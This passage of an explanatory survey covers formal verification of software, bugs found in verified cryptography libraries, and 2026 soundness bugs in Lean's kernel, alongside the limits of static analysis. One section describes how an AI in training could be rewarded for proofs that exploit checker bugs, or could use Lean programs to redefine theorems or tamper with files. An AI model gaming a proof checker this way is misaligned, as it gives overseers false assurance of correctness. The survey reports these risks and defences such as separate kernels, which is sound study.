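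Programmers prevent this by writing *constant-time* code, which does the same work whatever the secret is. Here that would mean comparing all four digits every time. However, a compiler may put the shortcut back because it gives the same answer sooner. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls this a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries. Bhargavan co-founded Cryspen, which makes such libraries, and acknowledges that Cryspen does not prove its compiled code safe from timing attacks.

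Processors also differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number, so code that works on one can give wrong answers on another. Bhargavan reports that this has caused bugs in HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the build tools add 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but bugs in the unverified C were more common. Users often found these bugs by running the library on processors that the developers had not tested.

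Programs also rely on the operating system for memory and files. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. They found 11 bugs in it, some of which would crash the system and any verified program running on it.

Sometimes nobody can write an adequate model of the environment. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, discusses a proposal to require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for people. Such a proof would need a formal account of how any piece of DNA affects the body, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

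### Thirteen faults in verified cryptography

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order fault that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

Another was in hpke-rs, which numbers the messages it encrypts with a 32-bit counter. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that in the version for release, the counter silently returns to zero when it runs out, after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption depends on never using the same number twice, and with one common cipher a repeat lets an attacker recover what the messages say. (Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company. It sells cryptographic audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs.)

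The other four were inside the boundary, in specifications and proofs. One was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step multiplies a whole number *y* by 3329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Since `div` always rounds down, the usual method is to add half the divisor first:

(3329 × *y* + 2^(*d* − 1)) div 2^*d*

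The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. When *d* is 4, the divisor is 16, so an input of 0 should give 8 div 16 = 0, but the specification gave 1664 div 16 = 104.

The running code had the right formula, so any attempt to prove that it matched this specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the verifier, F\*, accept that module's proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found a similar problem with a lemma that all 12-bit numbers (up to 4,095) fit in one bit, apparently copied from the one-bit version. The project's status page listed the module as fully verified, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the lemma.

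A second mistake in the ML-KEM specification left out a conversion step in encryption. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes the last of the four, an incorrect specification of a multiplication instruction on Intel processors. Other proofs assumed this specification was correct, so they could not be relied on even if every step in them was valid.

In reply to the first findings, Bhargavan argues that verification can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, but that it never meant an absence of bugs. Bhargavan describes libcrux as young, pre-release software whose documentation records which parts have a proof, and lists what users still have to trust, including the Rust compiler, F\* and the system libraries. Bhargavan also admits introducing one of the bugs, in code that never ran on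 the test machines.

Bhargavan also wrote in the reply that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published its three findings from inside the boundary the same day. Each was a mistake in a specification or a proof, and none made the running code give a wrong answer. "Vulnerability" is therefore a strong word for them, and Bhargavan's statement arguably still holds for the code itself.

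Kobeissi's criticism of the documentation is harder to answer. Bhargavan writes that every change must "reverify all the code" before the project accepts it, while Symbolic Software found modules whose proofs no automated run ever checked. Both could be true if the run includes every module but accepts some without checking their proofs. In that case, the words "fully verified" on the status page would have misled readers. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has proofs that are checked.

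Cryspen has since changed some of its practices, and now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory with every release that fixes bugs. Its security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults it addresses. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found that both had the same types of failure but differed greatly in how clearly they stated what their proofs covered and how regularly they ran the proofs.

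The case shows that specialists can leave a false lemma in place for months when nothing checks it. It is not evidence of how often AI makes such mistakes, because neither side says AI wrote this code.

### When the proof is about a model

The lean-zip theorem is at least about the program that people run, but AI-written proofs are often about a separate model of a program, which an AI writes after reading the code. Tolmach and Klaus point out that if the model leaves out an error path, the proofs will still succeed. They prefer translation software that follows fixed rules, because correcting a rule corrects every translation that uses it. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, as Andrews and Zhang did for CPython.

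A proof may fail for a correct program if the model of the program includes situations that never occur, and it may succeed for a faulty program if the model leaves out situations that do.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a specification language for programs that do several things at once or run on several computers. The benchmark splits recordings of each system into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. It then checks whether the AI's TLA+ description allows each step.

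In a later post for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, the team reported that leading AI models' descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the real system and 41% on satisfying key safety and progress properties. When the team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several servers, Claude produced a description very close to the specification in a well-known research paper. Etcd follows the method in that paper but divides the work into different steps.

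Claude Sonnet made two errors in its description of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, and each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude's version kept the old votes too, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in ZooKeeper. It also ignored messages from a later round of the election, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then processes the message. Claude's version therefore left out states that the real system enters in every election, and a proof about it would not cover any fault in those states.

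The 46% is for AI models without tools to test and revise their work. The same team's agent, Specula, now gets full marks for matching the eleven systems and for their properties. But full marks cover only what happened in the recordings. In one run, the recordings never included a particular way of taking a lock, so the benchmark could not check that operation.

### The restaurant and the bank

A formal model can match the code perfectly while both are wrong about the outside world. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, used Claude agents to model and check the payment software of the author's own Thai restaurant. Claude models had written the payment code, which has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company, Finix, in agreement.

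A tool explored every state of the model and found no errors under the failures the code was designed to handle, such as lost replies. When Dubray added further failures, each one broke a required property. The audit found seven gaps in all. The most serious occurs if a member of staff cancels a sale just as the till is asking Finix to create the charge. There is no charge to cancel yet, and Finix then creates one. If the customer taps a card, Finix takes the money while the till shows the sale as cancelled and keeps no record that anyone could use to trace the payment. In two other test runs, the till accepted $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid.

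All these runs used an emulator, a program that stands in for Finix. Dubray then sent a request to Finix's own test service and found a mistake that the emulator had hidden. If the till gets no reply about a charge, it repeats the request with the same key so that Finix won't charge the customer twice. Finix replies that the charge already exists and gives its number. The till's code looked for that number in the wrong part of the reply, so the recovery steps that depended on it could never run. The emulator put the number where the code looked for it, because both were based on the same misunderstanding.

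Dubray also asked seven AI systems to write their own models of the payment code. In the simplest of three formats, the models written by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched all 101 recorded steps in every attempt. But the recordings came from runs with the emulator, so a perfect score does not mean a model matches Finix.

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) recommends reviewing and proving the specification and leaving the code unread. In the paper's banking example, an AI wrote a 106-line program for transferring money between accounts. The main theorem is that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. It holds because one balance goes down by the same amount that another goes up.

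This is a theorem about the specification, and Farchi states that nobody proved the code follows it. The program does add up all the balances before and after each transfer, and reports an error if the totals differ. This check would catch money disappearing during a run, but not money going to the wrong person.

A formal version of the specification, also written by AI, had this kind of gap. It did not require the paying account to belong to the user making the transfer, so it allowed one customer to spend another's money. The theorem still held because such a transfer also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found the omission by reading the specification.

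The proof also assumes that the two accounts are different, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Suppose a program looks up both balances, subtracts $10 from one and adds $10 to the other, and then saves both results. If someone transfers $10 from an account to itself, the second result overwrites the first and the account gains $10. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof without a condition that the accounts differ.

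### Proofs about machine code

Proofs about compiled code avoid the gap between a model and the program. They also remove the compiler from the trusted base, because any mistake in compilation appears in the instructions that the proof is about. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries and DeepMind's about Signal are of this kind.

The drawback is much more detail. Leip and colleagues worked with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which runs a lot of code before a program's own code starts. Its function for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the processor they chose. The simpler library in Anthropic's RISC-V proofs does the same job in 14 instructions with four jumps.

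Their proof still assumes that the program runs on the same processor as their test machine, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. On another processor, glibc may use a different comparison function, which the proof does not cover. The theorem also does not rule out the program crashing or getting stuck during start-up, before its own code begins.

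The xv6 proof removes the operating system from the trusted base as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled system and a few programs that run on it. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world`, apart from a specified set of errors. The theorem covers eight processor cores working at once and power cuts at any moment. The proof took 102 days and is about 1.6 million lines long, for a system with 6,657 lines of source code.

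The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that never printed would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. The proof does not rule out one program obtaining another's secret data, and it assumes that real hardware behaves like the researchers' model of it. For the processor, they used the formal description adopted by RISC-V International, the organization responsible for the design. They found a bug in that description and another in the software that translates it into Lean.

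## Errors in the proof checkers themselves

Even a proof about the exact bytes of a running system relies on the program that checked it. A flaw in the checker, called a *soundness bug*, could let it accept a proof of a false statement, and anything can be proved from a false statement. Suppose a checker accepted a proof that 0 = 1. Adding 99 to both sides gives 99 = 100, so three shares of 33 cents add up to 100 cents, and the faulty original bill splitter can be proved correct. Programmers usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true.

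### Why only the kernel has to be right

Most of Lean's code helps build proofs rather than check them. It reads what the author typed, fills in steps the author left out, looks up earlier theorems and searches for proofs. Mistakes in this code need not make the result wrong, because it outputs a proof with every step spelled out, which the kernel then checks from the beginning. Mistakes by an AI that writes proofs need not make the result wrong either, since the kernel rejects any false step.

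Large AI-written proofs would have little credibility without this arrangement, because nobody could read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) illustrates the change in scale. People needed about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That proof is about 500,000 lines long. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached 13 million lines in 11 days, which is equal in length to more than two Kepler proofs a day.

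### When the author might find a hole

A person who makes an honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to get it past a faulty kernel, because the mistake would have to fall exactly where the fault is. An AI in training may make an enormous number of attempts, and its reward may depend on whether the kernel accepts them. If an attempt passes because of a bug, training rewards it like a real proof and makes the model more likely to do it again. The same pressure also encourages vacuous proofs, but reading the specification would not reveal an exploited bug, since the theorem could be exactly the one the user wanted.

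A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use them for notation and automation, but a dishonest author can use them to change what the word "theorem" does, pass a malformed definition directly to the kernel, or tamper with other files on the computer. According to the Xena post, Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

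So far the worry is mostly theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. He said there had only been publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models came across some kernel bugs while trying to cheat in training, but offers no evidence that they did.

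### A summer of kernel bugs

For many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Other systems were affected too, including Rocq, the proof assistant that checks Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries, where Claude helped find seven soundness bugs.

In July, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept any theorem. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains, an attacker could use the bug only through a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. For proofs from a source they don't trust, the developers recommend a tool called *comparator*, which the bug did not affect. It exports the proof as plain data, confirms that it proves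 the theorem the user asked for, and has it checked in a separate process.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

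The disproof was invalid because it relied on a kernel bug. Three days later Gopinathan, who had earlier used Claude to attack lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on one part of some complicated definitions of new kinds of data. The code that reads ordinary Lean files would have caught the problem, but Kumar's proof bypassed that code.

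Some people suggested removing the features that make such a bypass possible. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also alter Lean's saved files or the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition whatever the rest of Lean does.

nanoda did perform the check that Lean's kernel skipped. But the old version had an unrelated bug elsewhere, and the proof used an expression that this bug let through. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) therefore urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. nanoda's own fix had come out a week before the report of the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. The episode was partly a stunt to launch Kumar's company, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, and anyone who reviewed the proof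 could discover the trick.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes, which led to six further fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists only one of the six as a soundness bug that affected people who used comparator without another kernel.

On 9 September the security company Trail of Bits published details of a flaw outside Lean's kernel. Ilunga used the flaw to produce a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean has a function that cuts up text, and it keeps two versions of it. Proofs refer to a logical definition, while the compiled code runs faster. The two versions gave different answers for some inputs. An author can tell Lean to run compiled code and accept the answer as part of a proof, so the disagreement was enough to prove a contradiction.

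Lean marked the result as checked, but it can also list a theorem's *axioms*, the statements its proof relies on without proving them. The list for this theorem had an extra entry beyond the usual three, a sign that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the flaw about three hours after it was reported, and a fix for the rest five days after the report.

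Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026). The first arose because the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change the results of later ones. The second came from a missing safeguard, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The third was a counter overflow in Lean's runtime, the same kind of fault as in the attack on lean-zip. The release also dropped support for old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could cause errors in the kernel.

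### Checking the proof again elsewhere

The main defence is to separate the proof from the author's code. Lean can export a proof as a file that contains only definitions and logical steps, with no programs to run. Someone else can then check that file with a different kernel, or on a different computer as well. In October, Lean gained a single command that exports and rechecks the proof inside a sandbox. Its strictest setting adds four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if it detects corrupted memory (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

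Extra kernels protect very well against accidental errors. If two unrelated checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and their errors were independent, only one bad proof in a trillion would pass both. That calculation does not apply to an author who is searching for a bad proof that passes both, because one is enough. A single proof can exploit a different bug in each checker, as Kumar's shows. Each additional kernel still makes such a proof harder to find.

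In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth having and reports knowing of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing full proofs for such checkers takes a lot of memory, and Paulson suggests that the checkers may not help when they are needed. Paulson prefers an older design that doesn't need stored proofs, because the programming language itself prevents any code except the kernel from creating a theorem. Paulson argues that systems that store proofs also seem to end up with much larger kernels.

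The record improved two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam had found up to then. Someone had gone looking for these bugs, so nanoda had not yet exposed a false theorem that anyone believed. Paulson has a point about the size of the kernel, but people can check a stored proof separately from any code its author supplied. This matters most when the author is an AI they have no reason to trust.

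Automatic verifiers such as Dafny and Verus usually do not allow a second kernel to recheck a proof, because their solvers do not output the proof steps. The user therefore has to trust the whole solver.

### Proving the kernel correct

Proving one kernel sound is a better defence than adding more kernels. Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and its soundness proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts is true of some structure in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. `False` is not true of any structure, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, assuming that set theory contains no contradiction.

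This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in that kernel matters only if the proof depends on it. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could also be faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, as a second kernel called con-ron, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to share a bug with Lean's. con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

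On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and used only the usual three axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, another independent kernel, had accepted it by that evening.

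The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written in other programming languages had accepted that file, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

Few software proofs will receive this much attention. De Moura also says that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to very large Lean projects. He mentions a mathematical project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion.

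### Six kernels and a wrong statement

Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch a wrong statement, because they all check the same one. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis wrote a statement that uses such a subtraction instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target exactly. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

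The bill splitter could have the same problem. If its postcondition required the sum of the shares minus the total to be 0, the original function would pass, and so would one that charged nobody, because 99 − 100 and 0 − 100 are both 0 under this rule.

On the evidence so far, wrong specifications and unproved code are a much greater risk to users than kernel bugs. People found the kernel bugs of 2026 by looking for them, and the ones in Lean generally needed deliberately constructed input. By contrast, Dafny accepted programs with no postcondition without anyone attacking it, and most of the vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries were in ordinary unverified code. Still, an AI that writes both a program and its proof is the sort of source for which Lean's developers recommend the extra checks, which take little effort for a small program.

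People disagree about how long this will last. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a formal methods researcher and a Lean programmer bet each other $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and still take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The researcher expects this to happen because training rewards cheating and models are improving quickly. The programmer also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch a false proof in time, since they can examine an exported proof from many angles and an exploit is hard to hide from all of them. The researcher would also win if the flaw were a subtly wrong theorem statement, a possibility the programmer admits to having thought about much less.

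## How static analysis works and why it must err

A proof needs a specification and usually hints such as loop invariants, but a scanner needs only the code because its makers have already chosen which faults it looks for. People can therefore run it on programs they cannot read. However, Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no tool that works without help and always gives an answer can be right about every program.

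### No perfect detector

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs, not how its code is written.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Suppose someone had built a perfect detector of division by zero. To find out whether some program M finishes, one could write a new program with two steps:

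```
run M, catching any error inside it
compute 1 div 0
```

The new program divides by zero if M finishes, and never reaches its second line if M runs forever. We could therefore learn whether M finishes from the detector's verdict on the new program, without running either program. That would solve the halting problem, so the detector cannot exist.

The same trick works for other properties with a different second line. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) applies it to a tool that can tell whether a variable always has the same value. The book's example program sets *x* to 17, runs M, and changes *x* to 18 if M finishes. Rice showed that the result still holds if the tool only has to be right about programs that always give an answer, so endless loops are not the only obstacle.

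The theorem rules out a method that is right about all programs, but it allows a correct answer about any particular one. Rice notes that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, it is easy to see that the original bill splitter divides by zero exactly when `n` is 0. The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains `div`, which a simple search can answer.

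Even some very short programs are hard to analyse. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a program that reads three whole numbers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. It has no loops, but for 65 years nobody knew whether any input would produce a yes. In 2019, a search that took over a million hours of computing found three numbers that work.

Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, lists three ways an automatic tool can fail: it may run forever, miss real faults or raise false alarms. A tool that always answers yes or no must therefore miss a fault or raise a false alarm on some programs. It can avoid missing any faults by warning about every line, or avoid all false alarms by never warning, but it cannot avoid both kinds of error.

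Some tools can also answer "unknown". *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026) tested tools that look for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination. Some tools mistakenly answered "no race" on programs that contained one. Answering "unknown" on those programs did not count as a mistake. A tool that always answered "unknown" would make no such mistakes, but it would be useless.

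### Matching patterns in the code

The simplest scanners compare code with a list of suspicious patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Bandit converts a Python program into a tree that represents its grammatical structure and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. Because these tools take grammar into account, a rule against a dangerous command need not flag a comment that mentions it.

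A pattern rule can detect a pattern without error because it only has to check the program's text. Its warnings can still be wrong because the pattern isn't always dangerous. For example, one Semgrep rule warns when a web server listens on all of its machine's network addresses. Lunghi and colleagues used a set of programming tasks whose specification requires the server to do this. A programmer who responds to the warning by making the server reachable only from its own machine will break the program.

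Pattern rules also miss faults that have no typical appearance. Lunghi and colleagues point out that these rules cannot detect mistakes in business logic or a missing permission check.

### Following data from source to sink

*Taint analysis* follows data through a program. It marks data from an untrusted *source*, such as a web form, as tainted. It then warns if tainted data can reach a *sink* (an operation where it could do harm) without passing through a *sanitizer* (code that makes it safe).

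*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) describes a real vulnerability that CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, detects. A function takes the ID number of a running program, inserts it into a text command and passes the command to the operating system. If someone supplies "42; delete everything" instead of a number, the computer may run both the intended command and the deletion. CodeQL traces the input through each variable to the call that runs the command.

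Programs also call libraries, whose code the analysis usually does not examine. It relies instead on hand-written summaries, such as "if the input is tainted, so is the output". If a call has no summary, the analysis treats its result as clean, so it may miss a real flaw. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary-looking changes to vulnerable code can make a CodeQL warning disappear while the vulnerability remains.

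The lists of sources and sinks also limit what the tool can detect. If the bill-splitting app imports guests' names from a chat service that is not on the list of sources, the tool will treat the names as trusted wherever they go. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) attributes both missed bugs and false alarms to fixed lists, because real projects often have their own undocumented inputs and outputs.

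A sink defined too broadly causes false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes one such alarm in Apache NiFi, a program that moves data between systems. CodeQL traced data from the network to a write operation and warned that an attacker could plant malicious code in a web page. But the operation only copied bytes between internal parts of NiFi, so no browser would run them.

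False alarms can occur even when the lists are right. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program makes a list of three items: the word "safe", the user's input and the word "moresafe". The program removes the first item, then puts the second of the remaining two, which is always "moresafe", in a database command. CodeQL still warns that the user's input could reach the database, because it does not determine which item the program takes.

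AI can write missing summaries, but a wrong summary could hide a flaw just as a missing one does. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) therefore has an AI agent write the summaries and then checks each one for soundness.

### Calculating with ranges

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can guarantee that some faults are absent. It works through a program using descriptions of values, often ranges, instead of the values themselves. If a bill is between 0 and 10,000 cents and the tip is between 0 and 2,000, the amount to pay is between 0 and 12,000. This one calculation covers every combination of bill and tip.

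A sound analysis makes sure that each range includes every value the variable can actually have. If the range of a divisor does not include 0, the program cannot divide by zero at that point, whatever the input. But the range may also include values that never occur, and these can cause false alarms. For example:

```
if this is a refund:  n = −1
otherwise:            n = 1
result = total div n
```

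When the two branches meet, the tool merges −1 and 1 into the smallest range that contains both, [−1, 1]. This range contains 0, so the tool warns of a division by zero that can never happen.

A more careful tool could analyse the two branches separately and find that neither divides by zero. However, Møller and Schwartzbach note that with *k* yes-or-no conditions, a tool may have to analyse the same line in 2^*k* situations, which is over a million for 20 conditions. Many of these situations are redundant, but avoiding the unnecessary work takes considerable effort.

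Loops cause another problem. If a loop adds 1 to a counter until the user stops it, the tool would calculate [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on without end. To avoid this, the tool jumps to a much larger range, such as "0 or more", which is called *widening*. This lets the analysis finish but makes it less precise. In one of Møller and Schwartzbach's examples, a program raises a counter only while it is below 17. If the analysis doesn't take this condition into account, it gives a range of 0 or more instead of the exact range, [0, 17].

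Abstract interpretation can be very precise when designers tailor it to one kind of software. Cousot reports that industry has used tools with few or no false alarms on particular families of programs. One such tool, Astrée, specializes in certain control programs written in C. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because nobody expects Astrée to be this precise on every program.

### Why the scanner misses the cent

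In the original bill splitter, `n` is whatever number of people the app passes in. If the app sets no minimum, the range of `n` includes 0, and a range analysis rightly warns about `total div n`. If the app first checks that `n` is at least 1, the warning disappears. A pattern rule that flagged every division by a variable would warn in both cases. Taint analysis would probably report nothing, because division is not usually listed as a sink.

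None of these methods would normally report the lost cent, because nobody has specified that the program must conserve cents. Møller and Schwartzbach distinguish faults that matter in almost any program, such as division by zero, from properties that a programmer has to state for a particular program. Conserving cents is a property of the second kind.

A pattern rule could flag every `div` whose remainder the program ignores. It would catch the lost cent, but it would also flag a program that rounds 135 minutes down to 2 hours.

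A programmer could instead add an assertion that the shares add up to the total. A range analysis that covers all bills would find only that the total and the sum of the shares are both 0 or more, which doesn't show that they are equal. The tool would therefore warn that the assertion might fail in either version of the function. The warning would be correct for the original and a false alarm for the repaired one.

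More advanced analyses track relations between variables, but many handle only relations that add variables together or multiply them by fixed numbers. These analyses cannot express the invariant for the repaired splitter because it contains *i* × *q*, a product of two unknowns. A deductive verifier can use this invariant because a person or an AI supplies it.

### Giving up soundness on purpose

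A tool could in principle be sound for a whole programming language if it assumed the worst whenever it could not tell what the code would do. Toolmakers avoid this because it can produce too many warnings. For example, the JavaScript command `eval` runs a piece of text as code. If that text is not available until the program runs, a sound tool has to assume that it could do almost anything, including setting `n` to 0, so a single use of `eval` could lead to warnings throughout the program.

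A practical tool may instead treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine the text in advance, according to *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015). This leaves a large gap, because very few big JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that was fully sound. They call a tool *soundy* if it is sound for most of a language, with specific and well-understood exceptions. They defend this compromise because covering every feature soundly usually makes a tool too imprecise, and often too slow, to be useful.

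*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) gives similar reasons and adds that unsound tools can need less help from programmers. Iranmanesh and colleagues, by contrast, write that security scanners put soundness first so that they overlook no real vulnerability, but CodeQL, the scanner they use, does not do this, because it loses track of tainted data at library calls that have no summary. CodeQL can overestimate the possible data flows in one part of a program and underestimate them in another, so it produces both false alarms and misses.

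Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, argues that false alarms generally do less damage than missed errors, while accepting that real tools have to leave some features out. That is reasonable if somebody checks the alarms. But Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that developers who get too many false alarms stop trusting the tool and ignore real ones. False alarms can therefore also lead to missed errors. A user who cannot read code is even worse off, with no easy way to tell a false alarm from a real one.

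Livshits and colleagues wanted researchers to state clearly what their analyses ignore, but many still do not. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from papers published up to the end of 2024 and found that many came with no account of their limitations. Most of the 246 looked for only a small set of well-known weaknesses.

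Running the program can reveal some gaps. Many analyses rely on a *call graph*, a map of which functions can call which others. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) notes that if one function calls another during a run and the call is not on the map, the analysis has definitely missed it. A run that reveals no missing calls is much weaker evidence, because other inputs might lead to different calls.

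### What Rust's compiler guarantees

Many programmers use a static check every day in the form of a *type system*. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a compiler that checks types will not build a program that divides a number by a name. It can usually check each function separately, using the declared types of the other functions, so it does not have to follow data through the whole program. Livshits and colleagues distinguish type systems from whole-program analysis for this reason. Type systems are not always sound either. Livshits and colleagues describe TypeScript's type system as unsound but very useful.

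Rust's type system also controls access to memory. Broadly, either one part of a program may change a piece of data or several parts may read it, but not both at once. The compiler also checks that no part uses the data after the program has freed its memory. For every possible input, these rules prevent data races and many of the memory faults that attackers exploit. The guarantee assumes that the compiler is correct and that there are no mistakes in code marked `unsafe`, where programmers can bypass some of the checks.

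Rice's theorem also applies to Rust, so the compiler has to reject some harmless programs to keep its guarantee. For example, if a function is declared to return a number but one branch returns text, the compiler rejects it even if that branch can never run. The programmer then has to rewrite the function so that it compiles.

The original bill splitter compiles in Rust without a warning. If `n` is an ordinary whole number and equals 0, the program stops with an error, which counts as safe in Rust because no memory fault occurs. A programmer can prevent this by giving `n` a type that excludes 0, so that the app has to check the number of people before it calls the function. This doesn't fix the rounding, so three people who split 100 cents will still pay only 99 in total.

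## How static analysis performs on AI-written code

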